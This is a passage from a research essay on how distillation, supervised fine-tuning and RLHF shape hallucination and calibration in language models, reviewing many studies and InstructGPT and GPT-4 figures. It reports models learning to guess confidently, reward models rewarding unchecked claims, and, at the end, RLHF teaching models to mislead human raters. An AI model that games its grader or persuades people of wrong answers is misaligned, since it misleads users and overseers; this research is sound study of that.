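| Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Average accuracy over the two tests fell in all five cases, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The 8B Llama student solved half of the AIME problems but lost 16 points on trivia. R1 scored higher on both tests than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, so the students did not simply inherit this weakness. Yao and colleagues found that distilled models tended to get stuck repeating one faulty line of thought, and that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

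These figures count only right answers, so they can't show whether a student made more false statements or failed to answer more often. Yao and colleagues also put sample questions and answers in the prompts. Guo and colleagues say this makes R1 perform worse, and it may have handicapped R1's students too. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) objects that comparisons between training recipes change the data, rewards and optimization all at once. That is a strong objection to ranking distillation against reinforcement learning, but it matters less when comparing one student with its own base model.

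Other tests support this. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and the flawed HaluEval, after models were trained on R1's traces. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the students had often picked up the teacher's overconfidence but not its knowledge.

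The problem also affects answers based on a supplied text. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student model with 600 million parameters closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in the quality of its article summaries, but it still tended to fabricate details when the article was short. It had learned to be specific like its teacher, even when the article gave few details.

A more controlled experiment suggests one reason why a model's reasoning can improve more than its factual recall. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They compared this method, called distillation, with ordinary next-word prediction on the same text. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall in students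 trained from scratch. In students that had already been through extensive pretraining, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

Suppose the text says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the teacher gives "1932" a probability of only 20%. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "1932" towards 100%, while matching the teacher pushes it towards 20%. Teachers were more confident about mathematics than about general web text. After pretraining, students knew 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain, so the teacher gave weak guidance on most of the facts they had not learned.

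He and colleagues reduced the problem by copying the teacher only where it was confident and using the original text elsewhere. This preserved about 97% of the factual recall that ordinary training gave, and the remaining gap closed after the later stages of training. The experiment shows that distillation need not damage factual recall, but the explanation may not carry over to R1's students, because they learned from written answers instead of probabilities.

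### How to tell style from substance

A student model's resemblance to its teacher is weak evidence of whether it learned more than style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much as R1 did, and suggests that writing this way may help with reasoning. For example, a phrase that introduces a second check of the arithmetic is stylistic, but it is useful if the model then does the check.

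Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked at whether student models divided their effort between problems the way their teacher, R1, did. R1 wrote longer traces for problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. For six of its students the correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for comparable chat models that weren't distilled from R1. The students matched R1's overall trace length but not how it varied that length from problem to problem. They were still more accurate than those chat models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%.

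Showing that a model has copied style without substance requires comparing the base model, the copy and the teacher on the same questions. If the copy has learned only style, it should move close to the teacher in length, layout and tone but stay near the base model in accuracy. The questions should be new, and the grader should accept a correct answer in any wording, unlike the exact-match scoring used in 2023.

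Raters can provide a further check if the experimenter removes the differences in style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes instructions for having a model shorten an answer without correcting its errors. If raters first judged the copy and ChatGPT equal, but clearly preferred ChatGPT once both answers were plain and short, style had been hiding a difference in substance. The experimenter has to repeat the test for each subject, since the 8B Llama student would appear to succeed in mathematics and fail on trivia.

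## Why copying good answers can teach a model to make things up

Some models trained on R1's answers picked up its overconfidence but not its knowledge. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had predicted something similar for models like Alpaca in an April 2023 talk on truthfulness, which The Decoder reported. He argued that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Even correct answers can cause this if they contain facts that the small model lacks.

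Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote the argument out in full the same month. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already made a more general version of it. It has four premises:

1. A model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer.
2. People who write example answers write what they know, not what the model knows.
3. Copying a fact the model lacks trains it to assert things without knowing them.
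4. Training on the model's own answers, with a reward for truth, avoids this.

Schulman's two examples are questions about Star Wars. The first is what genre it is, and almost any language model has learned in pretraining that the answer is science fiction. The second is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called. The answer is *Solo*, but Schulman imagined a model whose pretraining text never mentioned the film.

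Suppose, with invented numbers, that this model gives "I'm not sure" a probability of 60% on the second question and spreads the other 40% evenly over 20 plausible titles, including *Solo*. The correct title then has a probability of 2%, and the loss is 3.9. SFT could lower the loss by teaching the model the title, or by moving all the probability from "I'm not sure" to the 20 titles. The second change would give each title 5% and lower the loss to 3.0 without teaching the model anything about the film. On the genre question, the same shift does no harm because the probability goes to an answer that the model already ranks above the alternatives.

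Goldberg points out that memorizing one film title would be harmless but not very useful, because developers want the training to carry over to other questions. The model may learn a habit of naming something plausible from the Han Solo question and carry that over. Goldberg applies this argument only to questions a model has to answer from its own knowledge. Summarizing a supplied article or writing a story doesn't raise the same problem.

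### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Training can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if the model has some internal sign of what it knows. Schulman thought models could estimate what they know, at least for simple questions. The SimpleQA results also suggest this, since the answers o1-preview gave most often were also the most likely to be right.

A more direct test is to train a model to abstain on some questions and see whether it abstains appropriately on new ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To classify the questions, they asked the model each one 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called a question unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and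 unknown questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to every unknown one.

On new questions, the resulting model answered 59% and got 62% of those right. A version fine-tuned on the true answers to all the same questions answered every new question and got 43% right. If the first model had abstained at random, its accuracy on the questions it did answer should also have been about 43%. Over all questions, the first model gave fewer wrong answers than the second (22% versus 57%), but also fewer right ones (36% versus 43%). So the model has a usable signal of what it knows, but the signal is noisy enough that it lost some correct answers by abstaining.

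Such a sign won't catch every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models which of two similar scientists fitted a description, when one decisive fact ruled out one of them. In a simple case, a model told that a physicist did not formulate special relativity may still choose Einstein over Fermi because it associates Einstein so strongly with the theory. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across models and reasoning settings. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Schulman's argument is about missing facts, so it doesn't explain these errors, and training a model to abstain on facts it lacks probably wouldn't prevent them.

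### Whose knowledge the examples contain

Gao argues that imitation causes problems whether the model has less knowledge than the person it copies or more. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. A model that copies this person will ask just as rarely, so when it lacks information the person had, it has to guess and then act as if the guess were certain. A model with more knowledge than the person learns to act as if it had less, for example by using a calculator as often as someone who is bad at mental arithmetic. Goldberg makes the same point about models trained on GPT's answers, which may learn to make up answers when they lack facts that GPT had, and to decline questions they could have answered because GPT declined them.

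It is harder to say how often examples contain facts that a model lacks. About 36% of the trivia questions that Gekhman and colleagues used were unknown to PaLM 2-S, but obscure facts are more common in trivia questions than in ordinary chat data.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples and tested it on facts held back from training. Its accuracy finished 7.4 percentage points below the best level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where it started. Ordinary chat examples therefore do some damage, though much less than in the experiments below, where the training data is packed with unknown facts.

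### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the number of training questions fixed and varied the share that were unknown to PaLM 2-S. This time every question came with its true answer. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. It usually did best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown questions made almost no difference. By 50 passes, the model had learned every answer in the training set, and including the unknown questions clearly lowered its accuracy on new ones.

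They also trained separate models on one kind of question each. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training questions | All new questions | New questions the base model always got right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Base model sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Base model rarely right | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
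| Unknown to base model | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The labels "always", "sometimes" and "rarely" simplify categories that depend mostly on the model's most probable answer to each prompt. After learning thousands of true but unfamiliar facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before (bottom right figure). It did better after training on facts it recalled less reliably than after training only on the facts it knew best.

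Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all their runs with mixed data:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known questions that the model has learned to answer, U is the same share for unknown questions, and accuracy is in percent. If half of the training questions are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 points. In the run with that mix, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

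Learning unknown answers to one kind of question also reduced accuracy on other kinds. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model less accurate on questions about who founded a company. This effect was smaller, with 3.0 in place of 8.3 in the formula. Gekhman and colleagues take the effect on other questions as a sign that the model was learning a general behaviour of answering without knowledge.

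These results support the argument only indirectly. The fine-tuned model answered every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether it became less willing to abstain. The model did get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, but forgetting alone could explain that. Developers can also avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or filtering out unknown facts. InstructGPT's SFT ran for 16 passes, which is between the two points in the table, so it is hard to infer how much the training would harm a real chat model.

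### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and found the same pattern. In a Qwen model trained on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

When Kaplan and colleagues updated all of the Qwen model's parameters, it learned 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones was 78%, compared with 96% after training on known facts alone. When they updated only the attention layers, which carry information between words, it learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. These results also answer readers of Goldberg's essay who objected that a model should simply learn new facts if fine-tuning updates all its parameters, as it does in pretraining.

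To find the cause of the harm, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and trained the model to assign each one to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", made by combining pieces of real place names, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no information about either kind, so they reasoned that both should cause equal harm if the problem was learning to answer without knowledge. They also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by code. The table shows results for 10,000 invented places of each kind, with similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning.

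| Invented name | Similarity to real city names | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Full name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the loss was 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar facts. In their mathematical account, learning one fact changes the score of each possible answer to another question by roughly

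learning rate × answer term × similarity of the two names

The answer term depends on which answer the training raised. The model represents the names "Bergadena" and "Milan" in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such updates, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan.

Penalizing the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier version of itself prevented most of the forgetting. With the penalty, performance on known facts dropped by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned the new facts. RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep the model close to the reference model.

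This is good evidence that interference caused most of the errors they counted. But they counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, whereas Schulman was mainly worried about questions it couldn't answer. A habit of guessing might also spread more easily between similar inputs, so a model could learn to guess about codes without becoming more likely to guess about cities.

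The two explanations may also overlap. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on little-known facts made models less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all the facts had appeared in pretraining. They proved that such training can lead a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it has stored the right one. A model that had learned to guess in this way would appear to have forgotten the fact.

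### Giving one question's answer to another

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way SFT could produce false statements. Training on one question and answer also changes the probabilities of answers to other questions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) divides this influence into three parts: how similarly the model treats the two examples, how far its prediction is from the training answer, and a normalizing term that accounts for its current probabilities.

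Ren and Sutherland paused SFT at intervals to measure the probabilities of several possible answers to 500 training prompts, according to Zhou and Frew's (2026) course slides on *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They used 5,000 examples from two preference datasets and six models with between 0.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Rephrased versions of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. But the correct answer to a different training question kept becoming more likely, even though it was irrelevant to the prompt.

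For example, a model trained on a question about Marie Curie and another about Lise Meitner might put a detail from Curie's life into an answer about Meitner, even if it knew both biographies. Ren and Sutherland call their explanation of hallucination hypothetical. They measured the probability of whole irrelevant answers, which can rise many times over and still be too low for the model ever to produce one. Their models were also small.

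### What a model does when it does not know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what determines a model's response to questions it can't answer, which the forgetting experiments leave out. They hypothesized that SFT teaches the model a "blind guess", the single probability distribution that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, and that the model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

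In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, in equal proportions. A model that can't tell which answer is right does best on the second set's unfamiliar questions by predicting 50% B and 50% C, which gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over four letters. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right letter.

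This is strong evidence because nothing in the new questions favored B or C, so the model could only have learned that preference from its unfamiliar training examples.

Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer. They trained three models:

- The first model trained on the true answer to every question. On unfamiliar new questions, it gave more and more wrong answers.
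- The second trained on "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions. It increasingly said "I don't know" as new questions became less familiar.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained about equally on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The first two models support Schulman's account of the Han Solo question. When training supplies a confident answer to something the model doesn't know, the model learns to answer such questions confidently. In the published version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour on TriviaQA with another base model, Mistral 7B. They note that their account explains little about questions that are partly familiar to the model, as many real questions are.

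### Hallucination before fine-tuning

Models can also hallucinate before SFT. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S where Benedict is located, before any fine-tuning, its answers included "Louisiana" and "New Mexico". The listed answer is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. Their prompts contained worked examples with answers, so the format called for a place name, and the model gave one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues on statistical grounds that pretraining alone makes some errors of this kind unavoidable.

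The way models acquire facts makes this plausible. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on an artificial recall task and found that performance stayed flat for a while before the models learned precise facts. If a model is still on that plateau for a rare fact when pretraining ends, it will probably have to guess when someone asks about that fact.

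Gao would not see this as an objection, because pretraining is also copying. People write web pages about what they know, and a model that learns to continue their text learns to match their confidence without having their information. But this matters for the claim that early chat training made models hallucinate, because SFT may have strengthened a tendency that was already there, or merely left it in place.

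### Example answers that admit ignorance

Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both taught models to abstain on short questions with SFT alone, after first measuring what each model knew. Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions that test a model's knowledge, because they can't tell what it knows, is therefore too strong for short questions. The measurement is essential, because Kang's third model was trained on random "I don't know" labels and did not learn when to abstain. It also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their questions, and a base model with different knowledge would need different labels.

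Long answers are harder to limit to what the model has learned. A biography may contain 30 claims of which the model has learned 20, and someone would have to write a version that leaves out the other 10. FLAME, a method from 2024, avoids this rewriting by fine-tuning the model on text that its own base model generated.

Schulman thought SFT could show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so. Goldberg likewise suggests starting with some examples of "I don't know", because a model that never gives that answer can't receive a reward for it.

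### Rewarding true answers

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates itself, so it no longer copies human answers that draw on knowledge it lacks. Whether this reduces guessing depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues used PPO to train two models on questions where abstaining was an option. For both models, the reward was +2 for a right answer and -3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was -3 for one model and 0 for the other.

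If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when p is more than 60%, so the model that could abstain for free should answer only then. For the other model, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining. As questions became less familiar, it guessed more often, while the model that could abstain for free abstained more often. PPO therefore taught the other model to guess, just as SFT had. Kalai and colleagues have since made a similar point about benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

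Those rewards came from an answer key, which developers don't have for most long answers. They can train a reward model instead, but a reward model also has limited knowledge. Kang and colleagues built two from Llama 2 7B to score biographies and plot summaries. They trained one on answers written by GPT-3.5 and the other on answers written by Llama 2. They labelled both sets of answers with the automatic version of FActScore, giving 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one.

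GPT-3.5's answers contained accurate claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the reward model trained on them learned to score unfamiliar claims high and greatly overrated answers about obscure subjects. SFT causes the same problem in the model that writes the answers. Llama 2's own answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model trained on those learned to score unfamiliar claims low.

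| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model's answers contained at least as many true claims as the SFT model's and far fewer false ones. When asked about the 1950s puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model generated a description of a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The last model's answer was only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. These gains may be somewhat inflated, since FActScore both labelled the training data and graded the results. Still, the comparison shows that rewarding truth can reduce hallucination, and that much of the benefit disappears when the reward model can't detect false claims.

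Early RLHF had a less suitable reward than any of these. Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model gave no useful signal of how much more accurate one answer was than another, and that labelers often lacked the information to check a claim. RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Gao had warned that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model applies to corrections in confidence as much as to any other change, so it limits the improvement that reinforcement learning is supposed to bring. One of Goldberg's readers pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT model had hallucinated less in OpenAI's tests than the versions trained further with RLHF.

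## What early RLHF did to hallucination and to answer quality

Goldberg's reader was referring to a table that OpenAI published when it announced InstructGPT in January 2022. The table compares GPT-3 with two versions of it, one trained with SFT only and the other, InstructGPT, trained with SFT followed by RLHF.

| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a closed-domain hallucination | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
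| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the SFT model. SFT alone was associated with a drop of 33.6 percentage points, and the rate after RLHF was 9.4 points higher than after SFT. Comparing InstructGPT only with GPT-3 therefore credits RLHF with a reduction that came from SFT.

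### Whether RLHF doubled the hallucination rate

The SFT model in the table was not the one that RLHF started from, so comparing it with the RLHF model doesn't isolate what RLHF did. Ouyang and colleagues trained the table's SFT model for 16 passes through the example answers. For RLHF, they went back to GPT-3 and trained it for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. The table has no hallucination rate for this second SFT model. If its rate was 12%, RLHF added about 5 points, but if it was 25%, RLHF removed about 8. A rate well above the first model's 7.8% is plausible, because after only two passes the second model probably still behaved more like GPT-3.

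Answer length could also explain some of the increase, though the table does not include answer lengths. Labelers gave one verdict per answer, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. On prompts that labelers wrote, half of the SFT example answers were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that copies such answers will tend to be brief. If every sentence carries the same independent risk of an unsupported statement, answers 2.3 times as long would raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%.

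Still, there is a reason to expect a real increase. The labelers who produced the preference pairs had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, and a summary with an extra plausible detail can look more helpful than one without it, especially to someone who does not reread the source.

The row also covers only a small part of what customers used the models for. Summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up about 9% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset, while open-ended writing made up 46%. Schulman's argument is about answers from memory, and the table has no hallucination rate for those. The low rate after SFT is therefore compatible with the view that SFT teaches models to make up facts in such answers.

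The paper by Ouyang and colleagues reports rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The GPT-3 figure matches the one in OpenAI's announcement, which suggests the same test, but neither document explains why InstructGPT's rate is 21% in the paper and 17.2% in the announcement. OpenAI trained RLHF models both with and without pretraining text mixed into the PPO stage, and in the paper "InstructGPT" normally means the models with it. The announcement may have used the models without it, or combined the three model sizes differently, but that is a guess. OpenAI also noted that customers were using updated versions trained with a slightly different method, so neither figure exactly describes the product.

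The fall from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is large on either figure, which is good evidence that SFT and RLHF together reduced this kind of hallucination. The evidence that RLHF undid part of SFT's improvement is much weaker, since it depends on comparing models with different starting points.

### The TruthfulQA scores

The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, where the SFT model scored slightly lower than GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored twice as high as the SFT model. If both results are reliable, RLHF made the model worse at sticking to a supplied text but much better at avoiding popular misconceptions.

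The second half of that conclusion relies on the automatic judge that gave InstructGPT too much credit for hedging. Evans and colleagues thought the judge probably also overrated how informative the answers were. InstructGPT's answers were nearly always long and usually mentioned something concrete about the subject without necessarily asserting it.

When people rated the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found only "small but significant improvements" over GPT-3, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. They thank Evans and Lin in the acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains. In the March 2022 version, they still wrote in the introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", although they called the gain small in the results section. In the later conference version,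 they wrote only "more often".

One result suggests that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at abstaining when asked. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

Without such an instruction, InstructGPT could hedge and make things up in the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It answered that there were many theories but no clear answer. Some experts, it said, believed eating a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state, though no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. GPT-3 answered that eating socks gives a taste of the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT's answer sounds more careful, but it is still based on the false premise and cites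 made-up experts.

Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to show a weakness, so it isn't evidence of how often such answers occurred. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. If so, the reward model learned to favor cautious wording, even when the caution was about the wrong thing.

### Preference pairs chosen for truth

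InstructGPT's labelers judged answers as a whole. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, tested RLHF with preference pairs that were about hallucination specifically. They started from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, neither of which had received any preference training, so the results compare RLHF with SFT:

1. The model answered questions from a benchmark covering five subject areas.
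2. GPT-4 listed the false statements in each answer and rewrote it, up to five times, until it found none.
3. The rewritten answer became the chosen one and the original became the rejected one.
4. A reward model learned from these pairs, and PPO trained the chat model against it.

Li and colleagues then used GPT-4 to extract the factual statements from answers to 1,000 other questions and judge each one. The table gives the average share of statements that were false, before and after RLHF, and the share of answers with at least one false statement.

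| Subject | Alpaca, false statements | Alpaca, answers with any | Vicuna, false statements | Vicuna, answers with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 30.9% → 28.3% | 75.6% → 67.0% | 27.8% → 25.9% | 72.6% → 70.9% |
| Finance | 29.0% → 28.7% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 25.3% → 23.9% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Science | 13.2% → 13.8% | 48.0% → 47.0% | 13.8% → 13.5% | 49.5% → 48.5% |
| Education | 28.9% → 26.3% | 78.8% → 64.0% | 27.6% → 25.4% | 70.8% → 68.3% |
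| General knowledge | 29.0% → 25.0% | 65.3% → 55.3% | 30.3% → 25.8% | 64.5% → 53.8% |

The share of false statements fell by at most 4.5 points and hardly changed in science. The share of answers with at least one false statement fell more in several cases. Li and colleagues observed that answers became more concise after RLHF, which would lower the share of such answers even if each statement were as likely to be false as before. This may explain most of the 15-point fall for Alpaca on education.

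GPT-4 both supplied the better answers and graded the results, so some of the gain could come from the models learning to write what GPT-4 accepts. The grading seems sound, since it matched human annotation more than 91% of the time in every subject when Li and colleagues checked it on ChatGPT's answers. But GPT-4 could also mark a statement "unknown", and those statements did not count as hallucinations, so a citation to a book nobody can trace might not be counted.

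The test was favourable because the truthful answer was ranked higher in every preference pair and the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, yet the gains were modest. The result still shows that PPO doesn't inevitably increase hallucination, which agrees with the larger gains Kang and colleagues got by rewarding true claims.

### Two OpenAI models trained on broader feedback

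Li and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained the first with a form of supervised fine-tuning and the second with PPO, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post that relays OpenAI's description of its models. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what RLHF did when the labels were not specifically about hallucination.

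| Subject | False statements, 002 and 003 | Answers with any, 002 and 003 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 15.1% → 14.3% | 34.9% → 46.4% |
| Finance | 18.2% → 16.7% | 41.5% → 56.0% |
| Science | 9.2% → 12.1% | 30.0% → 43.1% |
| Education | 17.8% → 19.5% | 37.8% → 58.9% |
| General knowledge | 25.9% → 25.3% | 44.5% → 70.5% |

The RLHF model was worse in every subject by the second measure, often by a wide margin, but by the first measure it was slightly better in three subjects and worse in two. The most natural explanation is that text-davinci-003 put more statements in each answer. If a quarter of all statements are false and errors are independent, 44% of answers with two statements and 68% of answers with four will contain at least one false statement. These percentages are very close to those in the general knowledge row.

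The two models may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Alpaca and Vicuna experiment. But it shows how RLHF could make a model seem to hallucinate much more even though its statements are about as reliable as before. The longer answer is worse for a reader who wants a short correct one, but it may be better for a reader who wants as many true facts as possible.

### GPT-4's truthfulness and calibration

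By 2023 OpenAI was also collecting preference data aimed at hallucination. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 gave Li and colleagues the idea of having GPT-4 list and rewrite false statements. The GPT-4 Technical Report says that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that the model after RLHF was much better. Because this comparison is with the base model, it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. It also can't show what ordinary preference data would have done, since the training data targeted false statements.

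In the same report, OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. The expected calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points for the base model to 7.4 after RLHF.

This could happen even with a perfectly accurate reward. Suppose a model is asked many questions with two possible answers each, and the answer it favors is right 70% of the time. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 70%, which is perfect calibration. Suppose PPO then trains the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns 0.58 on average if it samples its answers 70:30 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.7 if it always gives its favored answer.

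The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this change but does not prevent it. With β = 0.1, the objective from the first section is highest when the favored answer has a probability of 99%. That answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model has become badly overconfident even though it gives more right answers. Rewarding a model for its best guess does not train it to give calibrated probabilities. GPT-4's calibration may have worsened for other reasons too, but explaining the result does not require assuming that labelers preferred false answers.

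Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities, but the loss of calibration can still affect them if it carries over to how confidently the model words its answers, or if a developer uses the probabilities to decide when the model should decline to answer. GPT-4 gave better answers on TruthfulQA after RLHF, and the calibration finding does not establish that it made more false statements.

### Approval of InstructGPT's answers

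Early RLHF clearly improved answers, judged by what people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). Labelers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often continued a prompt instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also put a prefix before each prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for a good one. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. They report that it also won 73% of the time against the largest SFT model, which had learned to follow instructions from labelers' examples, so RLHF improved approval over SFT as well as over the base model.

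Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few dozen contractors. However, OpenAI hired both groups of labelers through the same companies.

Some of what labelers approved of was useful. If quality means doing what the user asked, early RLHF improved it a great deal. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the customer's task and to obey limits such as a maximum of two paragraphs. Labelers could judge this without checking facts, since an explanation of the moon landing is clearly a better response to a request for one than a list of other things to explain.

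The results were less favorable on tests with answer keys. Even with pretraining text mixed into the PPO stage, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation from French, though it did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. OpenAI also compared GPT-4's base and RLHF models on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. RLHF had made GPT-4 far easier to use, but the average score barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% for the RLHF model.

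These tests and the preference ratings cover different tasks, so they can't show whether labelers approved of wrong answers. That would require measuring approval and correctness on the same answers.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human arguments, then trained it further with PPO in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

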